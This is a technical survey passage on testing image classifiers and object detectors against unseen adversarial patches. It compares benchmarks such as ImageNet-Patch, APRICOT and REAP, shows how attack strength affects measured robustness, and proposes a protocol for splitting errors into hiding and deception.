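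*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches combined with natural noise lower the accuracy of ten ImageNet classifiers more than patches alone. It doesn't show whether patch-trained models share this weakness. Nobody seems to have tested a patch-trained model on a benchmark of natural occlusion, where objects are partly hidden behind trees or cars. Good results on such a benchmark would be evidence that patch-trained models tolerate hidden regions in general, but the random-color experiment shows that such tolerance doesn't necessarily protect against optimized patches.

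An experiment could separate the texture shortcut from the optimizer account by varying a patch's texture and its optimizer independently. It would attack one patch-trained model with four patches per image, two made with PGD and two with a gradient-free search such as Sparse-RS, all using the same mask. In each pair, a penalty on the difference in Gram matrices would keep one patch's texture close to that of the training patches and the other's close to that of photographs. A grey patch would measure the effect of hiding the pixels, and the same attacks on an undefended model would show whether some of the four are stronger than others.

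If the model relies on a texture shortcut, the patches with photographic texture should reduce its accuracy more than the others, whichever optimizer made them. If its resistance is specific to the training optimizer, the gradient-free patches should reduce accuracy more, whatever they look like. An occlusion-invariant model would be equally accurate under all four patches and the grey one.

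## How to test a patch defense on unseen patches

A model can appear to resist unseen patches only because the test attack is too weak to find the ones that fool it. Rao and colleagues measured how much attack strength matters by attacking four CIFAR10 models with 8x8 patches at random positions. The table gives robust error in percent, with three attempts per image in every column except the last.

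| Model | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained on random colors | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Trained at a fixed position | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Trained at random positions | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

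The error of the model trained at random positions reaches 57.2% at 1,000 attack steps and is still rising quickly, so a longer attack would probably do more damage. Between 10 and 50 steps, however, the error rises by only 0.4 points, so someone who doubled the attack from 25 to 50 steps could easily conclude that more steps would barely raise it.

Most of these patches are unseen for the model trained at a fixed position. Its accuracy on them seems to be about 65% when the attack uses 50 steps, but it is 26% when the attack uses 1,000. The apparent loss of accuracy from the new positions, measured as the difference between the last two rows, also depends on the attack. It is 15 points with 10 steps, 26 with 500, 17 with 1,000, and 38 with 30 attempts of 100 steps.

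The attacks in the last two columns each use 3,000 steps per image in total. Three long attempts did far more damage than 30 short ones to the model trained at random positions, but slightly less to the model trained on random colors. A tester therefore needs both long attacks and many starting points.

### What existing benchmarks vary

Four public benchmarks cover different parts of the problem. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) provide ten ready-made patches for testing classifiers. They optimized each patch on 20 photographs, then pasted the ten separately onto 5,000 others, producing 50,000 images. Anyone can test a new model on these images without optimizing a patch.

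The benchmark places one 50x50 square patch on each 224x224 image, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted by up to 68 pixels from the center. It therefore doesn't test other sizes, shapes or numbers of patches, and an unrotated patch never reaches the outer 19 pixels.

The APRICOT photographs, collected by Braunegg and colleagues, vary in distance, viewing angle, lighting and scene. Each contains one printed patch, either a circle or a square, and all the patches are the same physical size. The photographs have no labels for ordinary objects, so a tester can tell when a detector reports something on the patch but not when it misses a real object nearby.

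APRICOT also has no photographs of plain cards for comparison, which matters because a patch's shape alone can cause errors. In the digital tests, detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. Liu and colleagues later added pixel-level outlines of the patches, so a tester could paint the patches grey in the photographs. This would be only a rough control, because the grey area would lack natural shading.

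REAP, the traffic sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, contains 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, it provides a perspective transformation that fits a flat patch to the sign's angle. A second formula adjusts the patch's contrast and brightness:

rendered patch = a * patch + b

The values of a and b come from comparing the sign in the photograph with a standard image of the same sign. Hingun and colleagues checked the method by photographing 44 signs with and without a printed patch and comparing the real patches with rendered ones. Gradients can pass through both transformations, so a tester can optimize new patches against any detector. The standard tests use one or two rectangular patches, always on the sign.

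Junhao Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the broadest comparison of detector defenses. They made 94 patches with 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and put each patch on 1,000 photographs. They ran eight of the attacks against all 11 detectors, which produced 88 of the patches.

Most of the defenses find the patch and cover it. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard had the best average scores. NutNet looks for regions that a network trained on clean images can't reconstruct, PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. The table gives the average AP50 for detecting people across all detectors and attacks, and the lowest AP50 for any combination of detector and attack.

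| Defense | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |

The first three are almost equal on average but differ by up to 15 points in their lowest scores. An average over attacks can therefore hide a serious weakness. Zheng and colleagues also found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately but did not protect detection best. A test should measure whether the model detects objects correctly, even if the defense works by finding patches.

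Their experiments also vary the size and number of patches. With YOLOv3, NAPGuard's score fell from 87.4 against one patch to 83.1 against three. Three patches cover more area than one unless each is smaller, so the extra area may explain some of the drop.

The shape test has a clearer problem, because each shape comes from a different attack. In the benchmark's supplement, SAC scores 48.9 against a square patch and 4.2 against a rectangular one, but we can't tell whether the shape or the attack caused the difference. NAPGuard scored 78.5 on the square, 74.1 to 77.4 on the irregular shapes and 52.2 on the rectangle. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles, but its lowest score was on the rectangle.

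### Ready-made patches and worst-case robustness

A ready-made patch is one optimized without using the defended model. Testing with such patches measures transfer, which is how well an attack on one model works on another. Accuracy against a few ready-made patches from the threat set can't be lower than worst-case accuracy over the whole set, and it may be much higher.

A detector can seem more robust than it is when tested only on patches made for another detector. In Braunegg and colleagues' digital tests, patches made for Faster R-CNN caused that detector to report the intended object in 50% of images, but caused SSD, another detector, to do so in only 4%. Patches made for SSD succeeded against it in 23% of images.

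Hingun and colleagues made a similar comparison on their adversarially trained detectors, using one 10x10-inch patch per sign. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The table shows the higher rate where they tried patches from two other adversarially trained detectors.

| Attacked detector | Patch made for an ordinary detector | Made for another trained detector | Made for this detector, one per class | Made for this detector, one per sign |
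|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| YOLOF | 13.5 | 7.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| DINO | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The paper's main results give 12.7 instead of 17.7 for YOLOF under the per-class attack. With either figure, fitting a patch to each sign was much more effective than using a patch made for another detector. In the first row, patches taken from the trained YOLOF did more damage to Faster R-CNN than per-class patches made for Faster R-CNN itself, so the direct attack had not found the best per-class patches.

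Ready-made patches are still useful for a quick first test. A model they defeat is not robust, but a model that resists them might still fail against a stronger attack. Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a preliminary evaluation and say that attacking the model directly is more accurate. They also suggest using their ten patches as starting points for other attacks.

Direct attacks can also make a defense look more robust than it is. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD held up well against their adaptive attack, but they couldn't obtain gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead. PAD may be robust, or it may just be hard to attack with gradients. For five other defenses, they reused the adaptive attacks from the papers that introduced them, although Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2020 that such attacks are often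 too weak.

### Training on one patch and testing on others

*The Unseen Adversaries* uses a held-out design, in which a program learns to recognize one patch pattern and is then tested on nine others. Vishesh Kumar and Akshay Agarwal took the ten patterns from ImageNet-Patch and repeated the test with each as the training pattern.

The program consists of a fixed network that turns an image into a list of features and a simple classifier that labels those features "clean" or "patched". On the training pattern, the best combination was VGG16 features with AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules. It was right 99.3% of the time on COCO photographs. But AdaBoost was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy on new patterns, where the best combination was a vision transformer with a linear classifier, at 79.9%, so testing only on the training pattern would have led to the wrong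 choice of defense.

Accuracy on new patterns also depended on the training pattern. With the transformer and linear classifier on COCO, average accuracy on the nine new patterns ranged from 73% to 86%, so a test with only one training pattern could have given either figure.

Like the patch detector of Braunegg and colleagues, this program only has to detect a patch, and nobody optimized new patches against it, so the experiment doesn't test patch adversarial training. All ten patterns have the same size and outline and come from the same attack, so the unseen patches are new only in pattern.

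Zheng and colleagues retrained three defenses on their own patches, leaving out all patches from two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. SAC's score against AdvCloak rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while that of Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" as a class to a detector, rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, rather than on Zheng's patches, lowered its score against AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9. More varied training patches seem to help, but the held-out patches were not designed against the retrained defenses, and a new attack that was could lower all of these scores.

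The same design would work for patch adversarial training if the tester excluded masks with a certain property, such as an elongated shape, from training and optimized every test patch against the trained model.

### A protocol for unseen patches

The following protocol combines the useful parts of these tests.

1. Publish the training budget. State the patch's area, shape, number, positions and pixel range, along with the number of attack steps and attempts. Without these details, nobody can tell which test patches are unseen.

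2. Set aside some test patches until the end. Choose all training settings using other patches, since a setting chosen for its score on a particular attack may not work as well on a new one. Braunegg and colleagues took this precaution with APRICOT, where the development and test photographs contain different patches and come from different photographers.

3. Measure accuracy on covered patches first, then change one property at a time. Change several together only after measuring each one separately. The table below gives an example for a classifier trained on single 50x50 squares anywhere in a 224x224 image. Test more than two sizes, because the ranking of DOA models changed with patch size. For transformers, include patches that don't line up with the token grid.

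4. Optimize every patch afresh against the defended model. Use far more steps than in training, and start from random colors, pieces of photographs and ready-made patches. Add a gradient-free search in case the gradients are misleading. Publish the error at each attack length, because an error that barely rises at first can climb steeply later.

5. Put plain grey patches and pieces of ordinary photographs in the same masks, as controls for hidden evidence and for misleading content. Run the same tests on an undefended model and on a model trained directly on the test patch. If the directly trained model does much better, the test patch is hard mainly because it is unseen.

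6. Report the worst case for each image, over all attacks and attempts together. If two attacks each fool 20% of images, average accuracy is 80%, but worst-case accuracy could be as low as 60% if they fool different images.

7. Print patches optimized against the defended model. Photograph each scene without a patch, with the adversarial patch, and with grey and photographic cards of the same size. Also print a patch made for an undefended model, to check that the attack survives printing. Report results separately for each distance and angle, since an overall average depends on how many photographs come from each.

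| What changes | Test patch | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | one 50x50 square | 2,500 |
| Area | one 70x70 square | 4,900 |
| Shape | one 100x25 strip | 2,500 |
| Number | two 35x35 squares, far apart | 2,450 |
| Area, shape and number | two 98x25 strips, far apart | 4,900 |

Small test sets can't support fine comparisons. For a measured accuracy p on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

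2 * square root of ( p * (1 - p) / n )

The 95% margin of error on accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 50% accuracy, and about 9 points with 40 images and 90% accuracy, as in the stop-sign test by Wu and colleagues. This margin covers only the choice of images, so a tester should also train several models with different random seeds to measure how much accuracy varies between training runs.

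### How much of the loss is due to deception

The grey patches make it possible to divide the errors caused by a patch into those due to hiding and those due to deception. Let N be the number of images the model gets right without a patch. Let G be the number of those it still gets right with grey patches, and A the number of those it also gets right under every optimized patch. Then

lost to hiding = N - G

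lost to deception = G - A

share due to deception = (G - A) / (N - A)

Each count includes only images that passed the previous test, so neither part can be negative. If the attack tries 30 positions, the grey patch has to be tried in all 30 too. Otherwise the attack has more chances than the grey patch to hide something important, and some errors caused by hiding get counted as deception.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a tester attacks two models with a pair of 35x35 patches on 1,000 images.

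| Invented results | Defended, 50 steps | Defended, 1,000 steps | Undefended, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without a patch (N) | 900 | 900 | 920 |
| Also right with grey patches (G) | 840 | 840 | 850 |
| Also right with optimized patches (A) | 780 | 560 | 50 |
| Lost to hiding | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Lost to deception | 60 | 280 | 800 |
| Share due to deception | 50% | 82% | 92% |

After the short attack, half of the defended model's errors seem to come from hiding, and the model looks nearly as accurate as it could be with part of each image covered. The long attack shows that deception causes most of the errors. The defense still helps a great deal, since deception causes errors on 280 images for the defended model and 800 for the undefended one. Deception's shares of the errors, 82% and 92%, are much closer together, so a tester should publish the counts too.

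Testing with patches cut from ordinary photographs can divide the loss in accuracy further. If the defended model gets 40 of the 840 images wrong with these patches, only the other 240 errors require an optimized pattern.

A better model might still recognize an object counted as "lost to hiding" from the parts that are visible. Grey can also mislead a model, as SAC's black squares sometimes did. Repeating the test with two or three plain colors would show how much the result depends on using grey.
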